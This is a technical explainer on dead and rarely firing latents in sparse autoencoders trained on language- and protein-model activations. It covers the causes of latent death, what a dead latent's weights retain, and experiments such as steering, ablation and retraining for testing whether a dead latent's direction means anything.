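Weakening the live latents doesn't revive a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every input. The autoencoder subtracts a shared bias b from each activation before encoding it, which changes the shift in the latent's pre-activation to w · (μ − b). The latent can therefore fire again only as b approaches μ. When the bias was frozen, such latents stayed dead throughout training.

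One reason the bias learns slowly is that weights multiply the input, while the bias is added. If a dimension is always 1,000, changing a weight by 0.01 changes the pre-activation by 10, but the bias has to move by 1,000 to cancel the offset. To check that the optimiser wasn't responsible, Simon and colleagues gave all parameters steps of the same size. The latents still captured the mean within a few thousand steps, however large it was. The bias captured about 60% of a mean of length 10 after a million steps, and barely moved when the length was 200 or more.

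The second reason is that the latents and the bias reduce the same error. Once the latents reconstruct the mean μ, little error is left to move the bias toward it. When Simon and colleagues froze all the weights and trained only the bias at γ = 20, it reached about 99% of μ within 120,000 steps. In normal training, it reached about 87% after a million steps.

How much this matters depends on γ. For γ up to 5, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. For γ around 20, it had reached about 90% after 2 million steps. That leaves a tenth of the original offset, equivalent to γ = 2, for which the formula gives about 2% of latents still below zero. For γ of 30 or more, the bias had reached only 50–70% of the mean after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

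At high γ, the recovery of some latents causes others to die. As the live latents weaken, some fall below zero and then depend on the slow bias. These new deaths cancelled about half the gain from latents entering the top k at γ = 20, and nearly all of it at γ = 30. By the formula, 44% of latents start below zero at γ = 30. Another 31% of all latents dropped below zero while the threshold fell, bringing the total to 75%, the lower end of the observed plateau. The number of dead latents hardly changed during this period, even though about a third of the dictionary changed status.

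AuxK prevents many of these new deaths up to about γ = 20 by giving latents just outside the top k a gradient that keeps them above zero. But it doesn't speed up the bias, and it gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. On layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, it reduced the share of dead latents at the end of training from around 75% to around 25%.

The absolute length of the mean activation also affects how many dead latents recover during training, though not how many are dead at the start. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 start with the same γ and the same share of dead latents, but the mean activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

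### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Removing the offset doesn't always eliminate dead latents. In a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from Evo1, a genomic model, 96% of latents started out dead. Removing the offset lowered this to 73%, and about 58% were dead after training. All of the remaining dead latents had positive pre-activations on some inputs but never ranked among the top k.

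Simon and colleagues trace the dead latents to a lack of variety in Evo1's activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. In Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 components account for 99% of the variance.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the centred activations vary along a single direction p, so that each one is t·p for some number t. A latent with encoder weights w then has pre-activation t(w · p). When t is positive, the k latents with the largest w · p always rank highest, and when t is negative, the k latents with the most negative w · p do. At most 2k latents ever fire, which for k = 64 is 128 out of 8,192. The other 98% are dead even though about half of all pre-activations are positive on any given input. With four directions instead of one, more latents fire, but many still have pre-activations that rise and fall with those of stronger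 latents and never exceed them.

To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance along Evo1's components. The share of latents that started out dead fell steadily from 73% and reached zero before the variances were fully equal. They found a milder version of the problem in the early layers of several other models, where 20–26% of latents started out dead after centring.

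Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. They measured the effective rank of activations, which estimates how many directions the activations substantially vary along. It is calculated by dividing the singular values (here, the standard deviations along the principal components) by their sum, then taking the exponential of the entropy of the resulting values. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all the singular values are equal. For the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, it was about 60% of the number of dimensions. It was around 90% for the outputs of MLP layers, which process each token separately, and for the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add.

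Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances, the squares of these standard deviations, so their percentages are lower for the same data. For example, two directions with standard deviations of 3 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.75 by Wang and colleagues' method and 1.38 by Simon and colleagues' method.

To see whether low rank goes with more death, Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents, the dead shares were:

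| Activations | Effective rank | 32 active latents | 64 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.06% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

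In every layer, the attention outputs have a lower effective rank and far more dead latents. But the rank can't be the only cause. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active latents, 46% of the latents are dead in layer 15 and 0.3% in layer 23.

Wang and colleagues also confined the initial encoder and decoder directions to the 768 components with the most variance. With 50 active latents, this reduced the number of dead latents in layer 15's attention output from about 16,144 to 4. Confining the directions to a random subspace made the results worse, so the benefit depends on which directions are used, not just on using fewer of them. In a dictionary of a million latents, the same change combined with SparseAdam reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

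This is good evidence that the starting directions matter, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of low rank from that of the offset. The biases in these autoencoders started at zero, so any non-zero mean would have shifted the pre-activations. Confining the weights to 768 directions also removes the effect of any part of the mean that lies outside those directions. Wang and colleagues say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

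### Silence without information about concepts

If a latent is dead at initialization, the cause is a random draw combined with the overall shape of the activations. Φ(−C/γ) has no term for the concepts the model represents. The synthetic data always had 100 true features, and changing a constant offset was enough to raise the dead share from very low to very high. A different random seed would also have left different latents dead. So a latent that starts out dead and never recovers is no evidence that the model lacks any particular concept.

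It is less clear how many dead latents in large language-model autoencoders have this history. Simon and colleagues mostly studied TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents, trained on the residual stream. They could train such an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model they tested. Centring also reduced death in ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so the offset matters there too. But in these designs, sparsity pressure causes more latents to die during training, and the formulas don't cover those deaths.

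The ReLU formula also doesn't include dictionary size, so it can't explain why Templeton and colleagues found a much higher share of dead latents in their larger dictionaries. If the activations had the same γ for every dictionary, the offset would have silenced the same fraction of latents at the start. The increase must come from what happened afterwards, such as slower recovery, the sparsity penalty, or latents that fire too rarely to appear in the window. A latent silenced by the penalty does carry a little information, because its direction reduced the error by less than it added to the penalty. But that depends on λ and on what the other latents had already learned, so the same direction might have survived in another run.

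## What do the weights of a dead latent contain?

While a latent doesn't fire on any of the training data, its decoder direction doesn't affect the training loss. Its final direction must come from something else, such as its random starting values, what it learned before it stopped firing, or side effects of the training method.

### Why every decoder direction fits equally well

Separate latent i from the rest of the reconstruction:

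x̂ = b + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Now suppose that fᵢ(x) = 0 for every x in the training data.

1. The last term is zero for any dᵢ, so neither the reconstruction nor the squared error depends on dᵢ.
2. The latent's share of the sparsity penalty, λ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖, is also zero for any dᵢ. The whole loss is therefore constant in dᵢ, and every decoder direction fits equally well.
3. The gradient for dᵢ on one input is −2fᵢ(x)(x − x̂) + λfᵢ(x) dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖. Both terms contain the factor fᵢ(x), so the gradient is zero.
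4. The gradient for eᵢ is a product of three factors: [−2dᵢ · (x − x̂) + λ‖dᵢ‖] × (slope of the ReLU) × x. The slope is zero when the pre-activation is negative, so this gradient is zero too. The same holds for the bias bᵢ, whose gradient lacks only the final x.

The first factor in step 4 is usually not zero. If the decoder direction pointed exactly along the part of the activation that the other latents leave unexplained, making the latent fire would lower the loss, but the zero slope would still block the gradient. A dead latent therefore gets the same zero gradient whether its decoder direction is excellent or useless.

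The argument holds for any number of dead latents at once, and also for TopK, where only the selected latents receive a gradient. JumpReLU is a partial exception, because training often uses an approximate gradient near the threshold, which can affect a latent just below it.

The encoder direction is less free because it has to keep the latent silent, but this constraint is weak. By the ReLU formula from the previous section, about 8% of random encoder directions are silent from the start when γ = 3, and nearly half are when γ is very large. The direction has hundreds or thousands of weights, and learning that such a latent is dead narrows it down only about as much as three or four yes-or-no answers when γ = 3, and one when γ is very large.

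The proof also requires that the latent never fire on any of the training data, which is stricter than not firing during the usual window. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would fire about 80 times over the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues trained on, and would receive a gradient each time.

### What sets the weights instead

The starting values matter most for a latent that never fires. Bricken and colleagues drew the encoder and decoder weights from a standard random distribution without tying them together. Gao and colleagues, and Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) in *Tokenized SAEs*, started each encoder direction as a copy of its decoder direction. If nothing changes the weights afterwards, a latent's encoder–decoder similarity is near zero with the first method and exactly 1 with the second.

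Encoder–decoder similarity can be a misleading test of whether a latent is alive. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) counts a latent as alive if this similarity is above 0.1. In the paper's language-model autoencoders, each latent's encoder and decoder start with the same direction, so without a weight penalty, a latent that had never fired would score 1 and pass.

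A working latent's decoder direction can also stay close to its starting value, so this closeness doesn't prove that a latent is dead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a JumpReLU autoencoder with about 160 active latents per input. After 5% of training, most of its decoder directions had barely moved, yet it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. The paper also tests autoencoders whose decoder directions must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, and reports that they perform strongly.

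A latent that fires for a while learns something, because each time it fires, training on the squared error moves its decoder direction dᵢ a little toward x − x̂, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The direction becomes a mix of its starting value and a weighted average of these errors. Once the latent stops firing, the main loss no longer changes dᵢ, so a latent that was useful for a billion tokens and then died could keep a useful direction until the end of training.

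Some training methods copy activations into the weights of dead latents. Bricken and colleagues periodically replaced a dead latent's decoder direction with a rescaled copy of a single activation that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. If the latent soon dies again, its decoder direction may still resemble that one example. The direction might then match real activations well even though the latent never learned a pattern across inputs.

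Adam leaves a smaller trace, because its running averages keep moving the weights briefly after the latent last fires. If the latent's gradient was steady until then, these remaining steps move each weight by a total of about 9 times the learning rate. With Dooms and Wilhelm's learning rate of 0.0001 and GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, this rotates a decoder direction of length 1 by at most about 1.4°.

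Weight decay can change a dead latent much more. It adds a penalty such as λ_w‖dᵢ‖², whose gradient does not depend on whether the latent fires. The loss is then lower for shorter vectors, but it still does not depend on their direction. Under plain gradient descent, the vector shrinks without turning. Adam can also turn it, because it rescales gradients so that large and small weights shrink at about the same speed. For instance, at a learning rate of 0.0001, both weights in (0.03, 0.01) lose 0.01 in about 100 steps, and the vector becomes (0.02, 0).

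Jedryszek and Crook added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, and most latents collapsed to zero. With 32 times as many latents as dimensions and k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still counted as alive. The encoder direction of a fully collapsed latent contains no information.

Their decoder directions couldn't collapse in this way because training held them at length 1. Many autoencoders have this constraint, which cancels the shrinkage from weight decay. A dead latent's decoder direction is therefore exactly as long as a live one's, so its length can't show whether the latent was ever active.

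The proof does not hold when training uses AuxK, the extra loss for dead latents. AuxK gives some dead latents a gradient even though they contribute nothing to the ordinary reconstruction, so their weights can contain information learned while they were classified as dead.

### What this means for latents with different histories

Without weight decay or an extra loss, a latent that never fired still has its starting weights, so its decoder direction is a random vector. If the encoder was initialized separately, the decoder direction doesn't reflect why the latent died. If the encoder started as a copy of the decoder, the decoder direction shares the encoder's tendency to point away from the average activation, which Simon and colleagues identified as the cause of many such deaths. This tendency is slight in any one latent and doesn't represent a concept.

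The weights of a latent that died later depend on when and how it died. If the sparsity penalty stopped it from firing within the first few thousand steps, its decoder direction is probably still mostly random. If it was active for a long time before other latents replaced it, the direction may match something the model represents. It is not always possible to distinguish these cases from the final weights alone, but copies saved during training can show when the latent last fired and how far its direction had moved by then.

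A nearly dead latent still receives gradients, so training changes its weights, but doesn't necessarily make them converge on anything useful. If a latent fires once in 10 million tokens and the autoencoder is trained on batches of 4,096, about 2,400 steps pass between firings, which is long enough for Adam's running averages to mostly fade. As calculated in the previous section, the next firing can then move each weight by about 32 times the learning rate in total. For the GPT-2 example above, this turns the decoder direction by about 5°. If the errors on successive firings are unrelated, 100 firings would turn it by about 40° in a random direction.

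### Thousands of latents with the same encoder direction

The best-known study of nearly dead latents is Nanda (2023), *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. Almost all of the latents fired at least once, but about 60% fired on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens and formed a separate hump in the histogram of firing rates.

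To measure how much these rare latents contributed, Nanda replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and recorded how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them alone scores 100%, the full autoencoder scored 92%. Removing the rare latents, which made up more than half the dictionary, lowered the score to 91%.

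The encoder directions of these latents were nearly identical. Nanda averaged them and found that 97.5% had a similarity above 0.95 to the average. On one input, 95% of the latents fired together. But their decoder directions varied widely, and no single direction accounted for much of the variation.

A second autoencoder with a different seed produced a cluster with almost the same average encoder direction (similarity 0.96). Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Nanda guessed that the direction reflected something true about the model, but couldn't find out what. It didn't correspond to a few neurons, to the average activation, or to any clear theme in the texts that activated it. Forcing the weights to be orthogonal to it didn't help, because a new cluster formed around another direction.

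In February 2024, Anthropic proposed that the latents in the cluster share a direction because it acts like a negative bias. They put almost all their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active on nearly every input, and such weights can lower a latent's pre-activation on every input.

The gradient could explain how this happens. When a latent fires and the penalty outweighs its usefulness, training subtracts a multiple of the encoder's input from eᵢ. Most neurons' values vary each time this happens, but the weakly active ones stay nearly constant, so the changes to their weights add up. Anthropic suggests that the weights on all other neurons shrink toward zero. Almost all latents put similar weight on the weakly active neurons, but the working latents, unlike the rare ones, also have large weights on other neurons.

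This account explains why dead latents have similar encoder weights, since training pushes all of them toward inactivity in the same way. Their decoders differ because they never learned a useful direction, and Anthropic describes them as "indistinguishable from random". The notes are informal, and their account of the gradients is a hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that some of its implications held up in larger models.

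A commenter on Nanda's post had already suggested that the rare latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so dying slows down as firing becomes rarer. If every 100 firings reduced a latent's firing rate tenfold, going from one firing in 100,000 tokens to one in a million would take about 39 million tokens. The next tenfold reduction would take 390 million, and the one after that would take 3.9 billion, nearly twice as many as Nanda used for training. Many latents would therefore still be dying at the end of any realistic training run.

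The commenter cited two findings by Bricken and colleagues. Longer training killed more of the rare latents, as would happen if they were dying slowly. Also, the dot product of the encoder and decoder directions was close to 1 for working latents but spread widely around zero for rare ones. A dot product near 1 is expected if a latent reads a signal and writes it back at about the same strength. When the dot product is near zero, the direction a latent writes has little to do with the direction it reads.

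The commenter then found the same spread of dot products in Nanda's autoencoder, but the rare latents' biases were not unusually negative. This was puzzling at the time because a strongly negative bias is the obvious way to silence a latent. Anthropic's later explanation would account for it, since the encoder weights can also silence a latent.

The hypothesis predicts that the latents keep getting rarer, but Nanda found that they started firing more often late in training. By the end, most of them fired between once in 30,000 and once in 10,000 tokens. This wasn't a reliable test of the hypothesis, because Nanda had been re-initialising latents that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, and a bug let the decoder lengths drift away from 1. The commenter proposed leaving some rare latents alone and watching whether their firing rates keep falling.

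If Anthropic is right, the similarity of 0.96 between seeds arises because the language model determines which neurons are weakly active, so every autoencoder trained on it has the same shortcut for silencing latents. The direction does depend on the model, as Nanda guessed, but it became common because of the autoencoder's training and needn't represent any concept. Agreement between seeds therefore rules out pure chance but not a training artifact.

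The average encoder direction of dead latents can be similar across seeds even if the latents never learned anything. Suppose a model has 512-dimensional activations and a very large γ, so that latents that start out pointing away from the mean activation, about half of them, never fire. In a dictionary of 8,192 latents, about 4,096 are then dead. Each is nearly orthogonal to the mean, with an average similarity of only −0.035. But averaging 4,096 encoder directions cancels most of their random parts, so the average has a similarity of about −0.91 to the mean. The averages from two seeds would then have a similarity of about 0.84, even though all the weights were random. Agreement between averages is therefore weak evidence of learning. This effect can't explain Nanda's cluster, though, because the individual encoders there were also nearly identical.

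### Latents that match nothing in another dictionary

If the decoder directions of dead latents are random, they should match other dictionaries no better than random vectors do. *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* (Huben, 2023), an early study, found a large group of latents that match this poorly. Huben compared six dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, all from the same 128-neuron layer of a small language model. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, Huben computed the maximum cosine similarity to any latent in a larger one.

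The scores formed two groups. When Huben compared the dictionary of 1,024 with the one of 8,192, one peak was close to 1 and the other was around 0.3. To interpret the lower peak, one needs to know how well a random vector would match:

1. Choose the axes so that the latent's direction is (1, 0, 0, …). Its similarity to a random vector of length 1 is then simply that vector's first coordinate.
2. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. The similarity therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 128, this is 0.088.
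3. In high dimensions, the similarity is approximately normally distributed, and the chance that it exceeds t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among M random vectors, about M·exp(−dt²/2) exceed t.
4. The best match lies roughly where this number is 1, which gives t ≈ √(2 ln M / d).

For M = 8,192 and d = 128, the formula gives 0.38. This is slightly too high, because step 3 overestimates how often large similarities occur. Using the exact distribution gives a typical best match of 0.33:

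| Size of the larger dictionary | Rough formula | Exact median |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 8,192 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The lower peak is therefore about where we would expect it by chance. Huben also generated random dictionaries of the same sizes, and their full distribution of scores below 0.5 was nearly the same as that of the learned dictionaries. The upper group is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the probability that even one of 1,024 random vectors would score above 0.5 against 8,192 others is less than 1%.

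As dictionary size increased, the number of well-matched latents grew, but the number of poorly matched ones grew faster. More than 90% of the latents in the smallest dictionary had a close match in a larger one, compared with less than 25% of those in the 4,096-latent dictionary.

However, Huben did not establish that the poorly matched latents were dead, because the study compared directions and didn't count firings. Huben lists dead latents as one possible explanation, along with latents that fit noise and meaningful latents that the larger dictionary missed. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the two groups partly reflect the two humps in the distribution of firing rates, which would mean that many of the poorly matched latents fire rarely rather than never.

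A chance-level score also doesn't show that the direction is random, because the score measures only whether two dictionaries agree. A direction that represents a real feature will score about the same as a random vector if the other dictionary contains nothing related to it.

Later work found poor matches among latents that do fire. In Jedryszek and Crook's autoencoders without a weight penalty, the average best match between seeds was at most 0.32. They ignored the sign of the similarity, which has the same effect as doubling M, so the formula gives a chance level of about 0.20 for their 512 dimensions and 16,384 latents. The matches were better than chance but mostly poor. They sampled 300 latents from one of these autoencoders, and all 300 received a valid description of the texts that activate them, so these latents evidently fired. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained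 on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found two groups when they compared seeds, and on Llama 3 8B only 30% of latents belonged to the well-matched group.

The chance level also depends strongly on the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, chance is about 0.08, so a best match of 0.3 would be far above it, even though the same score is uninformative in Huben's small model.

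### Measurements on strictly dead latents

Nanda's cluster consists of latents that fire, and Huben's study doesn't record whether latents fire. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have systematically compared the decoder directions of latents that never fire over a large sample with those of live latents and with random directions. The claim that dead latents' decoder directions are random rests mainly on the proof and on what is known about initialization.

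The logit lens can be used to examine a latent's decoder direction even if the latent never fires. It multiplies that direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts internal activations into a score for each possible next token. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applied this method to a layer of GPT-2 small and measured how lopsided the scores were and how many extreme values they had. For most latents, the scores looked roughly like a bell curve with some outliers, which were often related words. Liu and Deng checked whether the ten highest-scoring tokens resembled one another and whether the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of latents passed on average. Both tests would work on dead latents, but the main results of both studies combine all latents.

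In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan, Agassy and colleagues (2025) studied 1,850 latents from Gemma-2-2B that had been labelled dead. They used the tokens associated with the latents to write new prompts. 62% of the residual-stream latents fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% of the MLP latents. Many of the latents labelled dead were therefore only silent on the original sample, and their weights may have received gradients throughout training.

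Jedryszek and Crook come closest to a direct measurement. They computed the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions, ignoring the sign. For random directions in 512 dimensions, this average is about 0.035. In the autoencoders with weight decay and k = 40, it was 0.042 among live latents and 0.036 across the whole dictionary. About 90% of the latents had collapsed, so nearly 99% of all pairs included at least one collapsed latent. The average for those pairs must also be about 0.036, almost exactly the same as for random directions.

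This is consistent with dead latents having random decoders, but it is a weak test. Jedryszek and Crook identified dead latents by their weights, without counting how often they fired. In the autoencoders without weight decay, the average for live latents also approached the random value as k increased, so working latents can have directions this spread out too.

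## What tests could show that a dead latent means something?

Researchers can rarely tell from a dead latent's weights whether its direction means anything, so they have to experiment. They can look for an input that makes the latent fire, push the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction, or remove that direction from the data and train a new autoencoder. Each test needs a control, because a random direction can pass any of them.

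### Some vector always makes a ReLU latent fire

A ReLU latent with a nonzero encoder direction e and bias b activates on every vector x for which e · x + b is positive. These vectors form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The vector x = t·e gives a pre-activation of t‖e‖² + b, so it activates the latent whenever t exceeds −b/‖e‖². Latent 3 in the first section's example has an encoder direction of length 1 and a bias of −0.5, so any t above 0.5 works. The same argument holds for JumpReLU, with the boundary where the pre-activation equals the threshold θ.

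A TopK latent may have no input vector that makes it fire. Suppose k = 1, all biases are zero, and one latent's encoder direction is the average of two others. Its pre-activation is always the average of theirs, so it can never exceed both. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained TopK autoencoders and then replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold, so that whether a latent fires doesn't depend on the others. Every latent with a non-zero encoder direction then fires on a half-space of input vectors.

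However, a language model can only produce activations in a small part of the space, and the half-space where a dead latent would fire may lie entirely outside that part. Only a search through real inputs can show whether it does.

### Trying other text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated some dead latents with prompts written for that purpose. A simpler approach is to try text from another source, such as chat conversations instead of web pages.

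Several studies have moved autoencoders in this way from a base model to its chat version. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that this worked well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for Gemma v1 2B, whose chat version has weights unusually different from the base model's. He and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 chat histories and found no significant loss of quality, except in the last layer.

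These scores describe whole dictionaries, so they don't show how many silent latents began to fire. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?* suggests that some latents may transfer to a fine-tuned model even when the autoencoder performs poorly overall.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by Kissane's group, found that the training text mattered more than the choice between base and chat model. The group trained two autoencoders on the same chat model, one with web text and one with conversations. They used each to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to do better than a single latent from the conversation one. They suggest that harmful requests are too rare in web text for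 an autoencoder with about 32,000 latents to learn one for them. The group trained only one autoencoder per dataset, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies between seeds.

This limits what a change of dataset can show. If the training text contains almost no harmful requests, a latent that never fires can match the refusal direction only by luck. Chat text might make it fire, but there is no reason to expect it to fire on refusals in particular. New text is more likely to reveal a meaningful latent if the training data included similar text but the sample used to count dead latents did not.

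Meaningless latents can also fire on new text. If the average activation on chat text differs from that on web text by a vector v, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder direction e changes by e · v on average. For random encoder directions, this change is positive about half the time, and a positive change may make latents just below the threshold fire on many tokens regardless of subject.

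Unusually long activations can also make a dead latent fire. In Mistral-7B, Kissane and colleagues found that about 0.2% of activations were more than three times the average length, mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. A latent with a bias of −0.5 doesn't fire on an ordinary activation whose dot product with its encoder direction is 0.2. If that activation were three times as long, the dot product would be 0.6 and the latent would fire.

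One control is to run a fresh sample of the original kind of text, equal in size to the new sample, to see how many latents would have fired with more data of the same kind. Llama Scope treats it as satisfactory if about 10% of latents are silent over 100,000 tokens, but that sample is so short that many of these latents would probably fire on more web text.

Another control is a set of random encoder directions with biases low enough that they never activate on the original sample. If the dead latents activate on chat text no more often than the random directions do, and the texts that activate them have no more in common, then the chat text provides no evidence that the dead latents represent anything.

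### Searching for an input, and measuring near misses

Researchers could also search for a prompt that activates the latent by changing tokens step by step to raise the latent's pre-activation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so a search might find gibberish that activates even a random encoder direction. Running the same search on random directions would show how easily this happens. A readable text on a clear subject would be better evidence that the latent means something, especially if other ordinary texts on that subject also activated it.

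If nothing makes a latent fire, how close it came to firing still matters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* measures this for latents that fire on a noun such as "shovel" but stop when an adjective such as "yellow" precedes it. For JumpReLU latents with threshold θ, it counts a pre-activation as near zero if it lies between −θ and θ, and as negative if it is below −θ. For other designs, it uses 0.1 in place of θ. Of the latents that stopped firing but had been active in the model's earlier layers, about 80% were near zero on the noun. These latents aren't dead, because they fire on the noun alone, but the same measurement would work for dead ones.

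The distance of a dead latent's average pre-activation from zero means little without the spread of its pre-activations. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the average is −6, the latent would fire about once in a billion tokens, so a very long sample might include a firing. If the average is −20, the latent would not fire in any realistic sample.

Researchers could test what a dead latent's encoder responds to without requiring the latent to fire. They could rank texts by the latent's pre-activation, check whether the highest-ranked ones share a subject, and do the same for random encoder directions. A pre-activation close to the firing threshold doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since random latents can also come close.

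### Pushing the model along the decoder direction

All these searches test the encoder. To test the decoder direction d, researchers can add α·d to the model's activations, where α sets the size of the addition, and see how the output changes. As a control, they can add a random direction of the same length.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, show why this control is too weak. They moved activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small by up to 101 units (two real activations are about 82 units apart on average) and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. On average, moving activations along live latents' decoder directions changed these probabilities more than moving them along directions drawn uniformly at random.

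But directions built without any latents also had more effect than uniformly random ones. Lee and Heimersheim built them by subtracting one random vector from another, both drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. These directions tend to point along those in which real activations vary most. Some autoencoders' latents had more effect than these directions and others' had less. Latents had larger effects in autoencoders that use fewer of them per input.

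Lee and Heimersheim left out dead latents, but the stricter control, which accounts for how activations vary, would be particularly important for testing these latents. A dead latent can point in a direction along which activations vary most without having learned anything. Bricken and colleagues' training method copies single activations into dead latents, and Wang and colleagues restrict the starting directions to the components with the most variance. Either method could make a meaningless direction look special compared with a uniformly random one.

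The result also depends on α. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that as activations move toward other real activations or random points, the output changes slowly at first and then sharply. A real feature's direction may appear to do nothing if α is small, and almost any direction may have an effect if α is large.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) bases the steering strength for a live latent on its highest activation, which it calls a conventional heuristic. A dead latent has no activation, so researchers would have to try a range of strengths and compare the effects across that range with those of the controls.

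The kind of change matters as well as its size. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found that strong pushes along random directions reduced the variety of words in a model's output by about a third. They also suppressed three latents together in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, by pushing against their decoder directions, which distorted the activations about as much as the random pushes did. With the latents suppressed, 7 of 72 completions contained placeholder text instead of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random pushes. So random pushes do damage, but it can differ in kind from the damage caused by suppressing latents the model uses.

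The same direction can also have different effects at different strengths, so a description based on one strength can be incomplete. One of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's latents fires on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". On questions about the model's identity, 87.5% of unmodified answers contained such a disclaimer. A strong push along the latent's direction eliminated these disclaimers. A push half as strong replaced them with a contemplative, philosophical voice, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

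When steering along a dead latent's direction has an effect, the effect may also come from a live latent with a similar direction. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that pushing the activation by α along one decoder direction also moves it by about α·c along another, where c is their cosine similarity. If c = 0.3, a push of 100 along the dead latent's direction moves the activation by about 30 along the live latent's.

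To test for this, one could construct a control direction with the same similarity to the live latent's direction v:

d′ = c·v + √(1 − c²)·u

Here u is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to v. If pushing along d′ has the same effect, the live latent is enough to explain it.

### Removing the direction from the activations

Switching off a dead latent has no effect, but the model's activations may still have a component along its decoder direction, and researchers can remove that component:

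x′ = x − (x · d)·d

Here d has length 1, so there is no strength to choose. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1.6% of an activation's length, so removing it usually changes little. But the effect also depends on how much the activations vary along d, so they should vary about as much along the control directions.

Sun and colleagues used a similar test on live latents in Gemma-2-2B that fire very often. Some of these latents mostly read a part of the residual stream that has little direct influence on which token the model predicts. The researchers suspected that this part instead controls the model's uncertainty. To test this, they removed information along the latents' decoder directions and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Some removals changed the entropy much more than removals for 50 randomly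 chosen latents, while others had almost no effect.

The change became much smaller when Sun and colleagues fixed the scaling factor in a normalisation step that they expected the effect to pass through. This is stronger evidence than a general change in output, because they predicted both the kind of effect and how it would arise. Researchers could run the same experiment on a dead latent, although its direction may not suggest a specific prediction.

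As of October 2026, no published study seems to have added the decoder directions of dead latents to a model's activations, or removed them, with suitable controls. Even a clear effect from adding a direction would show only that the model responds to it. Adding a direction can create activations that no text produces, so the model might never use that direction on its own. An effect from removing a direction would be better evidence of use, because removal takes away only what is already there.

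### Retraining without the suspected directions

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, were artifacts of autoencoder training. Many researchers had suspected that dense latents don't correspond to anything in the language model.

The experiment used TopK autoencoders on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B:

1. Train an autoencoder and find the subspace spanned by its dense latents.
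2. Remove that subspace from the activations and train a new autoencoder on what remains.
3. As a control, remove the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and train another autoencoder.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared in step 2. Almost none did, whereas many appeared in the control. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents in any of the autoencoders.

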